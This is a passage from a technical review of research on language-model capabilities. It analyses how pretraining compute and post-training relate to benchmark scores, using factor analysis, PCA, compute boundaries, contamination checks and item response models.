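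The large jump in reasoning appears only in the davinci comparison, which is the least reliable. According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 is based on code-davinci-002, a newer model trained on code as well as text, and text-davinci-003 is an improvement on text-davinci-002. Some or all of the jump may therefore come from different pretraining.

These factor scores are rough, because the analysis estimated 81 loadings from only 29 models and fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, while researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into largely the same three groups. The drop in language modelling still matters, because an analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard could not detect such a drop. None of the leaderboard's six benchmarks tests the prediction of ordinary text.

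### Principal components and compute

Ruan and colleagues used a larger and cleaner sample, with 77 base models from 21 families. Their eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages.

The first step was a PCA on the scores, keeping three components. Each model's position is S = γB, where B is its list of centred scores and γ holds the weights. PC1 explained nearly 80% of the variance and the three together about 97%. PC2 emphasises mathematics and programming, and PC3 mostly reflects programming.

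The second step is the linear relation between a model's position and log C within each family. Compute also moves models along PC2 and PC3, though less regularly than along PC1, so a shift on PC2 or PC3 does not by itself show that something other than compute contributed.

The third step predicts accuracy on a new task from the same position:

accuracy ≈ h σ(w·S + α), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The weights w measure how much each component matters for the task, α sets the task's difficulty, and h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1. The function σ is S-shaped, so accuracy changes slowly near the bottom and top and quickly in the middle. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in large models can therefore come from steady movement along the components. To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and predicted the results of the other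 30. On tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as three-digit subtraction, the components predicted the larger models' accuracy much better than compute did.

Compute predicts less well because families differ so much in what they get from it. The tables of Ruan and colleagues include four base models with fairly similar compute:

| Base model | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
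|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 71 | 0.270 | 0.763 | 0.012 |
| Llama-2-7B | 84 | 0.438 | 0.777 | 0.128 |
| Qwen-7B | 101 | 0.598 | 0.785 | 0.317 |
| Yi-6B | 108 | 0.641 | 0.766 | 0.159 |

MMLU scores range from near chance to 64%, while scores on HellaSwag, the test of common sense, hardly change. The models rank in a different order again on HumanEval, a programming test. Differences in compute this small can't explain the pattern, so it must come mostly from how the developers pretrained the models, including the data they chose. Pretraining can therefore also move models off the compute line, so a post-trained model that lies off its family's line needs to be compared with its own base model.

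Ruan and colleagues also convert positions into compute. They fit w·S + α = m log C + b to the Llama 2 base models and solve for C, which gives the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model on the task. This scale is convenient, but it gives a figure for every model, including one that post-training has moved in a completely different direction. If a tuned model's figure on some task is three times its actual compute, that therefore doesn't show that tuning had the same effect as more compute.

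The "post-training techniques" whose effects they predict are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, and self-consistency, which takes the most common of several sampled answers. Neither changes the model's parameters, so neither is post-training in the sense used here.

### Similar components, different positions

Ruan and colleagues ran a separate PCA on instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that three components explained about 98.6% of the variance. These components resemble the base-model components, but this is not evidence that tuning moves models along the same dimensions as compute, because each PCA subtracts its own group's average scores. If tuning raised every model's score by 40 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 5 on another, the components would not change.

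Tuned models also inherit the differences between their base models. In this sample, MMLU scores range from 0.26 for Dolly-v2-12B to 0.86 for GPT-4. Even when every model in a collection has had some tuning, the quality of the base model can account for most of the variation. *Safetywashing* gives a clear example with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded to match human preferences, which tuning also aims to satisfy. Across chat models, MT-Bench scores correlated at 0.79 with PC1 and 0.80 with training compute. Those correlations compare chat models with one another, so they don't measure how much any of them gained from tuning.

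The tables of Ruan and colleagues allow a direct check on Llama 2. Meta trained the 7B and 70B base models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the larger one used ten times the compute. The tables give six benchmarks for both base and chat versions:

| Change | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | Winogrande | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | +0.260 | +0.143 | +0.096 | +0.097 | +0.059 | +0.171 |
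| 7B, base to chat | +0.033 | −0.002 | +0.008 | −0.023 | +0.066 | −0.006 |
| 70B, base to chat | −0.064 | −0.027 | −0.015 | −0.032 | +0.079 | +0.018 |

In both pairs, the largest gain is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This gain is larger than the gain from ten times the compute. Scores on the other benchmarks barely changed or fell. Projected onto the compute direction, chat tuning is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.17 for the 7B model and by 0.75 for the 70B model, with cosines of 0.33 and −0.41. As in the Qwen2.5 example, the shared base model biases one cosine up and the other down, so the sign is uncertain. Either way, tuning reproduced very little of compute's effect on these six tests, even though base and tuned models have similar components.

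Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, avoid the problem by placing base and tuned models on the same axes. Their model gives family i a level of skill k that depends on its parameter count s and training tokens t:

θᵢₖ = αᵢₖ + βₖ₁ log s + βₖ₂ log t + βₖ₃ (log s)(log t).

All families share the slopes β, but each has its own intercept α. Because the base and instruct versions count as separate families, the difference between their intercepts estimates how much post-training changed the skill. A table of loadings and an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate then convert the skills into benchmark scores.

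On 12 benchmarks from both versions of the leaderboard, predictions were best with three skills, which Maia Polo and colleagues called reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Instruction tuning raised instruction following in every family they plotted, and it changed this skill much more than parameters and tokens did. Its effect on knowledge was mixed. They describe its effect on reasoning as moderately negative in one place and as following no clear rule in another, which suggests a small effect of uncertain sign.

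This is better evidence for a separate dimension than any comparison of two PCAs, but it depends on the number of skills. With two skills, instruction following merges with the others and the effect of tuning is no longer visible, and with four the interpretation no longer holds. The common slopes also imply that tuning moves a skill by the same amount at every size, which fits poorly with the Llama 2 pairs, where MMLU rose for the small model and fell for the large one. Maia Polo and colleagues also assume measurement invariance by giving base and tuned models the same loadings and benchmark constants. If tuned models only got better at giving answers in the required form, the change would appear as a gain in skill.

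### One general factor in larger samples

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied methods from intelligence research to version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU. The others were HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

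The average correlation between tests was 0.73, above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human test batteries. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that model gave impossible negative variances. They instead used a general factor for all 12 tests plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated its strength.

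Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, which they estimated accounted for about 25% of its variance. Most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters, and the median model had only about 7 billion. The remaining variance must come from something other than size, but they had too little information about training data, token counts and fine-tuning to identify the source. Their sample mixes base and tuned models, so post-training could account for much of the remaining variance or almost none of it. Instruction following could not have emerged as a separate factor because no test in the battery measured it directly.

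Later studies have also found a single factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one on both versions of the leaderboard. Some benchmarks were still correlated after accounting for that factor. The study suggests, without testing this, that the remaining correlation may partly reflect fine-tuning for strict compliance in some models and for open-ended reasoning in others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 newer models and ten benchmarks.

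### Is the general factor only model size?

Kearns objects that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size, because language models, unlike people, have a design parameter that predicts their scores on most tests. If a factor analysis leaves out parameter count, the factor interpreted as general ability may just be size.

If g were defined solely by the number of parameters, the claim that post-training does not raise g would be true by definition, because post-training ordinarily leaves that number unchanged. No benchmark result could then support or undermine the claim.

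Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size affects the latent abilities and the abilities affect the scores:

F = w log n + ε,

B′ = LF + E.

In this model, n is parameter count, w is the effect of size on each ability, and ε is the part of an ability that size does not explain. L contains the loadings, and E contains the errors specific to individual tests. B′ contains the transformed scores. For a test with guessing rate c, Kearns replaces the score B with ln[(B − c)/(1 − B)], up to a shift and a change of scale. This turns the S-shaped relation between ability and score into a straight line.

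The data are the scores of 4,395 models from version 2 of the leaderboard on 19 BBH subtasks. Kearns fitted five factors and compared models with and without the transformation and with and without size. The largest factors took these shares of the variance that the subtasks have in common:

| Scores | Size included | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | no | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | no | 41%, 37%, 14% |
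| Transformed | yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the ordinary analysis (top row), size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor (R² = 0.474). The transformation broke up that factor before size entered the model (middle row), and adding size to produce the full model (bottom row) changed almost nothing. This contradicts Kearns's conclusion that including size exposed the factor as an illusion. A more even split of variance among several factors also does not show that the abilities have little in common, because the split depends on the choice of axes.

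As a more direct test, Kearns took a preliminary step of removing the effect of size from every subtask to see whether the scores still moved together. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the leading dimension, fell by only a fifth (from 11.70 to 9.34). Models of the same size therefore still differ in a general way across subtasks. Size also still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the structured model's three main factors, so the abilities they represent are not independent of size.

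The fit statistics support the argument less than they appear to. Adding size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh fit against complexity, but this shows that size helps predict the scores, which nobody disputes. The model with size did slightly worse on measures of absolute fit. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as fit worsens, rose from 1,547 to 2,127. A likely reason is that the model lets size affect the subtasks only through the five abilities, while in reality it also affects some subtasks directly.

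Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict a subtask left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 subtasks in turn, the prediction rule used the lowest 80% of scores, and the test was to predict the top 20%:

| Predictor | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| PCA, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

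The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns's test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated. Pairing them by subtask suits the design better, but the p-value is still about 0.18. A single subtask, on ordering events in time, accounts for 70% of the gap between the two models. These results are weak grounds for preferring the structured model to PCA.

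The last row of the table is much stronger evidence that the latent abilities reflect more than model size. Parameter count predicted the missing subtask with three times the error of the structured model. The two errors should have been about equal if the abilities reflected only size. The differences between models of equal size also carry over to tasks outside the analysis.

That rules out the strong form of the objection, but the data don't show how much of the ability not explained by size comes from compute. Parameter count leaves out training tokens, and two 7B models can differ several-fold in how much text they were trained on, so part of this ability is probably due to compute. Some could also come from better pretraining data or from post-training, since the leaderboard mixes all of these. All 19 subtasks were multiple-choice, so the analysis doesn't cover written answers, where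 Qwen2.5 gained most from post-training.

The objection is still partly right. Scale supplies much of the variation in these collections, so it strongly influences the direction of the general factor, g. If post-training improved a model in a very different pattern, g might rise only slightly, however useful the improvement. A small change in g after post-training can therefore mean that the model gained little, or that it gained a lot in ways that scale does not produce. To tell these apart, we need the individual benchmark scores of models with the same pretraining.

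## Gains and losses from post-training at fixed pretraining compute

Models post-trained from the same base model share its pretraining compute, so comparing them shows how far post-training alone can move each benchmark score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the scores that post-training can reach at each level of compute. It combines existing results for about 5,000 models, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with new evaluations of about 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The new evaluations follow the leaderboard's procedure and include model families, such as Qwen3, that were released after the leaderboard closed.

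### The best scores at each level of compute

For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues estimate a boundary: the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. The boundary is an S-shaped curve,

q(C) = y₀ + L σ(a + β log₁₀ C), with β ≥ 0.

Here y₀ is the curve's lowest value, y₀ + L is its ceiling, and β controls how steeply it rises. The condition on β prevents the curve from falling as compute grows. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it (weights of 0.98 and 0.02), which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data.

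The best score would be a poor substitute for this boundary, because it tends to rise with the number of attempts and one unusual model can determine it. For example, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.83 on BBH and 0.48 on MATH Level 5. The next-best models made from the same 1-billion-parameter base model reached 0.36 and 0.08.

To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve on each period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that does not depend on compute.

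### Where post-training raises scores

One measure of post-training's effect is the gap, the distance from a base model's score up to the boundary at the same compute. The other is the lift, the best score among models made from a base model minus that base model's score. Both are large on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much smaller on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR. This pattern holds across the observed range of compute.

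Qwen2.5-7B gives an idea of the sizes. Alibaba pretrained it on about 18 trillion tokens, which puts its compute at about 8 × 10²³ operations. The table compares the base model's scores, from Jin and colleagues, with the boundary at 10²⁴:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B base | Boundary at 10²⁴ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| BBH | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
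| MMLU-Pro | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| GPQA | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| MuSR | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

As in the earlier Qwen2.5 example, these gaps are far from the proportions that extra compute would produce. The smaller ones may owe little to post-training, because the boundary covers all model families and a base model can fall short of it if another developer had better pretraining data. The lift avoids this problem by keeping the base model fixed, but it uses the best of many attempts, so luck can inflate it. On MuSR, where a score has a standard error of about 0.018, the best of 100 fine-tunes no more capable than their base model would still score about 0.045 higher than it if their errors were independent. Luck of that size could explain much of a small lift, but not gains like those on IFEval and MATH.

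The lift on each benchmark can also come from a different model. One contributor's fine-tune may be best on IFEval and another's on GPQA, so the six lifts together may not describe any real model, and projecting them onto the compute direction would be misleading.

Zhang and colleagues also found that base models with more compute quite often score lower than those with less, whereas the top scores after post-training rise much more steadily with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than its base score does. The reason may be that base scores partly depend on how well a model happens to handle the test's format, and post-training removes those differences. But the best of many scores also naturally varies less than a single score, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

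### Rising ceilings in mathematics

MATH is the main exception to the stable boundaries. More of the later models than expected scored above the curve fitted to earlier ones there, and the same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval in the first comparison. The models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves continued the trend on MATH, mostly at high compute. If better post-training worked like extra compute, the boundary should have risen on the other benchmarks too.

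A second analysis uses parameter count and release date instead of compute. It gives these estimates of the 98% boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The latest small models score near the ceiling on MATH but get only about half of MMLU-Pro right, which suggests that broad knowledge still depends much more on scale. Size still matters for mathematics too, and on a log-odds scale its late-period effect is larger on MATH (0.76 per unit of log parameter count) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). Larger models' advantage on MATH looks small because scores have little room to rise above 0.94.

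This second analysis does not hold pretraining compute fixed. A recent 13B model may have trained on many times more text than an early one, and on text with more mathematics. Some of the rise from 0.03 to 0.94 must therefore come from pretraining, and the estimates don't show how much. The same uncertainty affects the drift at fixed compute, since developers improved their pretraining data over the same period.

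### Why only the first component rises with compute

Zhang and colleagues also ran a PCA on the benchmark scores. The first three components explained about 95% of the variance. When they fitted the same kind of boundary to each component, only the boundary for PC1 rose clearly with compute, while those for PC2 and PC3 were almost flat. They take this to suggest that progress from compute is concentrated along one dominant dimension.

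In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, PC2 and PC3 also rose with compute. Both results can be right because the components differ. Ruan and colleagues derived theirs from base models and a battery that included programming, whereas Zhang and colleagues used post-trained models and a battery that includes IFEval. Differences in post-training probably account for some of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' lower components, although they report no loadings that would confirm this.

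The two studies also measure different relationships. Ruan and colleagues fitted a line within each family, while Zhang and colleagues fitted one boundary to models from all families. PCA makes the components uncorrelated across the whole sample, so if PC1 follows compute closely, PC2 cannot correlate strongly with compute overall. PC2 could still rise with compute within every family if the families start from different levels.

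Caution is also needed because the shape of the boundary can depend on the sign of the principal component, which is arbitrary. The boundary follows only the top 2% of scores and never slopes downwards, because β cannot be negative. A component that fell steadily as compute grew would therefore produce a flat boundary, but reversing its sign could produce a rising one.

Even a truly flat boundary would show only that models with more compute do not reach higher values on PC2 and PC3. Post-training is a plausible cause of the remaining variation, given the recurring directions that Jin and colleagues found among models with the same base model, but pretraining data, leaked test questions or quirks of individual benchmarks could also cause it. To attribute PC2 or PC3 to post-training, researchers would need to measure how far post-training moves base models along those components.

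### Leaked questions and training for the test

Gains on MATH might also come from contamination, which means that test questions appeared in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked for this by giving models only the beginning of each question in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half of them, which would be very unlikely if it had never seen the problems. Given the first 80%, it answered 63.8% of the questions correctly.

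Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model with additional pretraining on mathematics, so the leak came before post-training. Memorised answers could raise the base model's MATH score and shrink the apparent gain from post-training. They could also increase that gain if the base model had memorised a solution but failed to present it in the required form, and post-training fixed the presentation.

The 98% boundary offers some protection against a single contaminated fine-tune. Benchmaxx may be one, though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of its scores. The boundary offers much less protection against a leak in a base model as popular as Qwen2.5-14B, because hundreds of fine-tunes would inherit it.

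On version 1 of the leaderboard, the boundary rose sharply between the first two periods on several benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA. By the third period, all the benchmarks had saturated, and only MMLU still had a clear relationship with compute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the tests were too old or severely contaminated.

They also looked for contamination in newer models by comparing results on MATH-500 with those on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Models released before the competition could not have trained on its questions. The regression was

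logit(AIME) = α + β logit(MATH-500) + γ (released after AIME) + error,

where a positive γ would mean that later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is weak evidence against a large leak of AIME questions, and it doesn't clear MATH-500, which every model in the sample could have seen. If later models had inflated scores on both tests, the comparison could miss it.

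Developers can also train for a test without using its questions. IFEval's types of instruction are public, for example, so anyone can generate new prompts of the same types and write a program to check the answers. A model trained this way would really get better at following those types of instruction, but might not improve on others. Fine-tuning every model on the same test task before comparing them would help show how much of a model's advantage comes from this kind of training.

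### Losses in ability and changes in behaviour

Because the boundary and the lift select the best scores, neither can show what post-training damages. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured damage directly with a suite built from 28 existing benchmarks. They divide what a model does into three groups:

- CAN covers what the model is able to do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and performance in several languages.
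- WILL covers its default behaviour, such as whether it agrees to answer, how much it says and how it formats the answer.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as following constraints, producing a required format, using tools and keeping commitments over a conversation.

The study began with seven models that had already had instruction tuning, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Each then received further instruction tuning, DPO, or both in turn, on a mixture of general data and either legal or medical data. The results therefore concern a second round of post-training and do not measure what a base model loses in the first. These are the relative changes after instruction tuning on the legal mixture, averaged over the models in each family:

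| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills (CAN) | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Coverage of the expected answer (WILL) | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers (WILL) | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting (WILL) | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Instruction following (HOW) | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

DPO did much less damage than instruction tuning, with an average change of −2.7% compared with −12.7% when the amount of data, mix of domains and learning rate were matched. Using DPO after instruction tuning also reversed some of the losses, shrinking Llama's fall in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Replacing the legal mixture with general data from Tulu 3 gave no consistent improvement, so the damage was not simply a result of specialising in law.

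The percentages in the table are not comparable across rows, because an answer can become 40% shorter without becoming worse, whereas a 10% fall in accuracy is a loss. The table therefore can't show that behaviour changed more than ability. Users who prefer short answers may also welcome some of the behavioural changes.

Correlations between changes in different capabilities are more informative. If further training lowered general ability, models that lost most on one capability should also have lost most on the others. But 67% of these correlations were weaker than 0.3 in absolute value, with a median of 0.21. Benchmark scores themselves correlate much more strongly across models, averaging 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' sample and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's. Noise in small changes weakens correlations, so these results don't rule out a general component, but they give little sign that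 one dominates.

Average scores can hide most of these changes. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Thede and colleagues note that models with large changes in default behaviour often kept their abilities when prompted appropriately. Some of the measured losses in ability may come from changes in behaviour. For instance, instruction tuning made Llama models write fewer reasoning steps, and shorter answers could lower accuracy on hard problems without removing the knowledge needed to solve them.

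### Which answers change

A model's score can stay the same while many of its answers change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of models question by question. It counts an answer as lost if it was right before a stage of training and wrong afterwards, and as gained in the reverse case.

On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses can produce both kinds of change. With k options and accuracies of a before training and a′ after it, Harmon and colleagues subtract

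(1 − a)(1 − a′)/(k − 1)

from the losses and the same amount from the gains. The term (1 − a)/(k − 1) estimates the share of lucky correct answers before training, and 1 − a′ is the share of wrong answers afterwards. Multiplying them assumes that the two are independent, but a model is likely to guess on the same hard questions both times. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, before and after training. Chance alone would then turn 7.5% of all its answers from right to wrong, while the formula removes only 3%. The excess is the same for gains and losses, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the net change is more reliable than either figure alone.

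The following percentages are for two models made from Qwen2.5-32B: Alibaba's instruct version and QwQ-32B, which had training for reasoning.

| Category | Instruct: lost | Instruct: gained | Instruct: net | QwQ: lost | QwQ: gained | QwQ: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 3.7 | 7.5 | +3.8 | 3.2 | 8.9 | +5.7 |
| Culture | 15.2 | 3.0 | −12.2 | 15.7 | 2.9 | −12.8 |
| Logic | 4.6 | 9.0 | +4.4 | 2.8 | 11.8 | +9.0 |
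| Knowledge | 15.3 | 7.7 | −7.6 | 13.2 | 9.0 | −4.2 |
| Language | 8.6 | 8.3 | −0.3 | 7.9 | 9.7 | +1.8 |
| Liberal arts | 5.3 | 4.6 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 6.3 | +3.2 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 4.5 | 15.9 | +11.4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | +21.0 |
| Maths, written answer | 3.9 | 18.6 | +14.7 | 1.1 | 54.8 | +53.7 |
| Science and technology | 4.4 | 9.5 | +5.1 | 2.2 | 13.8 | +11.6 |

Both models improved in mathematics, logic and science but declined in culture and knowledge. However, "culture" consists of only two BBH tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also grouped the tests partly by how similar their gains and losses were, which makes the differences between categories look sharper.

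The gains in science seem to conflict with the leaderboard results for Qwen2.5-14B, where instruct models scored lower than the base model on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. But the testing procedures differ. Harmon and colleagues asked post-trained models to reason in writing before answering, while on MMLU they gave base models worked examples without written reasoning. The leaderboard allows no written reasoning on its multiple-choice tests. Some of the gain in science and multiple-choice mathematics may therefore come from the chance to reason in writing, and the rest may or may not be new ability.

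Question format also makes the most severe losses harder to interpret. OpenMath2, a mathematics model made from Llama 3.1 8B, lost 28.8% of its answers overall and gained only 4.2%, with a net fall in every multiple-choice category. Its net score fell by 10.2 points on multiple-choice mathematics but rose by 12.7 on written mathematics. Trouble with the multiple-choice format explains this split better than a loss of mathematical ability, so the overall losses may not reflect a collapse in general ability.

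Harmon and colleagues found similar problems when they read individual answers. Some models trained on code gave a number when the question asked for an option letter, or put the answer inside a Python program, where the scoring rule missed it. Specialised coding models also appeared to forget much less when the prompt included worked examples. As a check, Harmon and colleagues had another language model extract the answers. This reduced the apparent losses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an extreme case, but left the overall trends unchanged. Scoring errors therefore explain some of the worst results, but many of the smaller losses remain.

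## Regressing latent abilities on model size and type of post-training

Paired comparisons hold pretraining fixed, but each one covers a single model family. Hardy and colleagues fitted one statistical model to more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used it to estimate how model size and type of post-training relate to general ability and, separately, to an ability specific to each of the six benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues also placed base and tuned models on common axes, but they used benchmark totals rather than individual answers.

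### The bifactor model

The data contain nearly 88 million answers, each marked right or wrong, from 4,287 models. The regression uses 4,281 of these models because six had no valid size. Average accuracy ranges from 12% on MATH Level 5 to 49% on BBH.

The measurement part is a bifactor item response model. It gives the probability that language model i answers question j of benchmark k correctly:

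P(correct) = σ(aⱼgᵢ + cⱼsᵢₖ − bⱼ).

Here g is general ability, sₖ is the specific factor of benchmark k, and b is the question's difficulty. The weights a and c, called discriminations, are the equivalent of loadings, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. If a question has a = c = 1 and b = 0, a model with zero on both abilities has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and raising either ability to 1 makes it 73%. A higher g also helps on the other five benchmarks, while a higher sₖ helps only on this one.

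PHI-4-Hindi, a model with about 15 billion parameters, shows why a specific factor is useful. In Hugging Face's results table, it scored 67% on BBH and 52% on MMLU-Pro but less than 1% on IFEval. A high g combined with a very low score on the IFEval factor could produce that profile, but a single ability could not.

The formula has no guessing rate, so a weak model's predicted accuracy can fall to zero even on four-option questions, where it should level off near 25%. This matters most for GPQA and MuSR, where the average model scored only 30% and 43%. Much of the variation in scores that low may reflect guessing habits instead of ability.

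The benchmarks have 20,743 questions in total, too many to fit at once, so Hardy and colleagues drew a small set from each benchmark, fitted the model, and repeated this 500 times. They then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

They chose the bifactor model after comparing six structures. Its comparative fit index was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for a single general factor and 0.34 for six unrelated factors, all short of the usual standard. Allowing the specific factors to correlate raised the index to 0.89, but that version predicted held-out answers much less accurately. The bifactor model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the correlated version. Six unrelated factors also reached 95%, so the evidence for the general factor, g, comes from the correlations between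 benchmarks and not from better prediction.

### Adding size and post-training

The regression part treats each latent ability as an outcome. For ability d of model i, submitted by contributor c,

θ = α + β log₁₀(n) + γ·w + u + ε,

with separate coefficients for every ability. In this equation, n is the number of parameters in billions, and w is a list of yes-or-no labels for the type of model. The term u is the contributor's effect, and ε is whatever remains. Fitting both parts together has an advantage over regressing ordinary scores, because a noisy benchmark would make the effect of size look smaller than it is.

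The analysis includes contributor as a random effect, treating each contributor's typical deviation as a draw from a normal distribution, so that fifty near-copies from one account don't count as fifty independent models. After the other controls, contributors accounted for 3% of the variance in latent abilities. The random effect does not correct for similarity among fine-tunes of the same base model from different accounts, which are common on this leaderboard.

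The published code raises a doubt about this step because it enters contributors through an argument called "random". According to the software's manual, R Documentation's *Mixed effects modeling for MIRT models*, that argument adds random effects to the question intercepts, while a separate one, "lr.random", models variation in the latent abilities. Run as printed, the code would give each contributor one shift common to all questions, which would leave a contributor who trained specifically for IFEval largely uncorrected. However, the printed code is probably not the exact code behind the results, because it also attaches g to the questions of only one benchmark, which would not give a general factor.

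For each coefficient, Hardy and colleagues report a slope reliability index,

R = β²/(β² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of the coefficient. They describe it partly as stability across contributors, but the appendix computes it from the variation between draws of questions. A low value therefore means that the coefficient depends heavily on which questions were in the draw. Solving for τ gives the typical spread, |β|√((1 − R)/R).

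The index is not a significance test. A coefficient that stays close to zero in every draw has a low R, even though it varies little between draws.

### The estimates

These are the coefficients, with R in brackets:

| | g | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log parameters | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.08 (0.39) | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.52 (0.57) | −0.05 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.20) | 0.04 (0.07) |
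| Chat template or instruction tuning | −0.22 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) | 0.29 (0.86) | 0.08 (0.19) | −0.03 (0.05) | −0.66 (0.44) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| Chat (RLHF, DPO and similar) | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | −0.92 (0.79) | −0.31 (0.14) | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.42 (0.37) | 0.52 (0.36) |
| Domain-specific tuning | −1.16 (0.98) | −0.80 (0.95) | −0.43 (0.86) | −0.46 (0.56) | −0.07 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.39 (0.45) |
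| Merges | −0.65 (0.89) | −0.79 (0.95) | −0.58 (0.80) | −0.64 (0.65) | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.24 (0.35) | 0.41 (0.31) |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | −0.61 (0.87) | −0.40 (0.35) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.14 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.80) |
| Continued pretraining | −1.51 (0.99) | −1.05 (0.86) | −0.74 (0.79) | −0.34 (0.26) | −0.17 (0.32) | 0.06 (0.07) | 0.72 (0.77) |
| Mixture of experts | −0.84 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | −0.29 (0.35) | −0.04 (0.10) | 0.11 (0.19) | −0.08 (0.27) |

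According to the software manual, models of this kind hold the variance of the latent abilities fixed, so a coefficient of 1 is roughly one standard deviation of the variation the regression doesn't explain. That unit differs between abilities, so a coefficient of 0.5 for the MMLU-Pro factor may not affect scores as much as 0.5 for g.

Model size is mainly associated with general ability (g). A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a 1.05 rise in g, with a spread of about 0.18 across draws. Larger models also score higher on the MMLU-Pro factor (+0.52), which fits the earlier finding that broad knowledge depends heavily on scale. On the IFEval factor, the coefficient for size is −0.08, with a spread of about 0.10. Its reliability is low because the effect is close to zero, but the result still shows that larger models are not noticeably better at following checkable instructions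 than smaller models with the same general ability.

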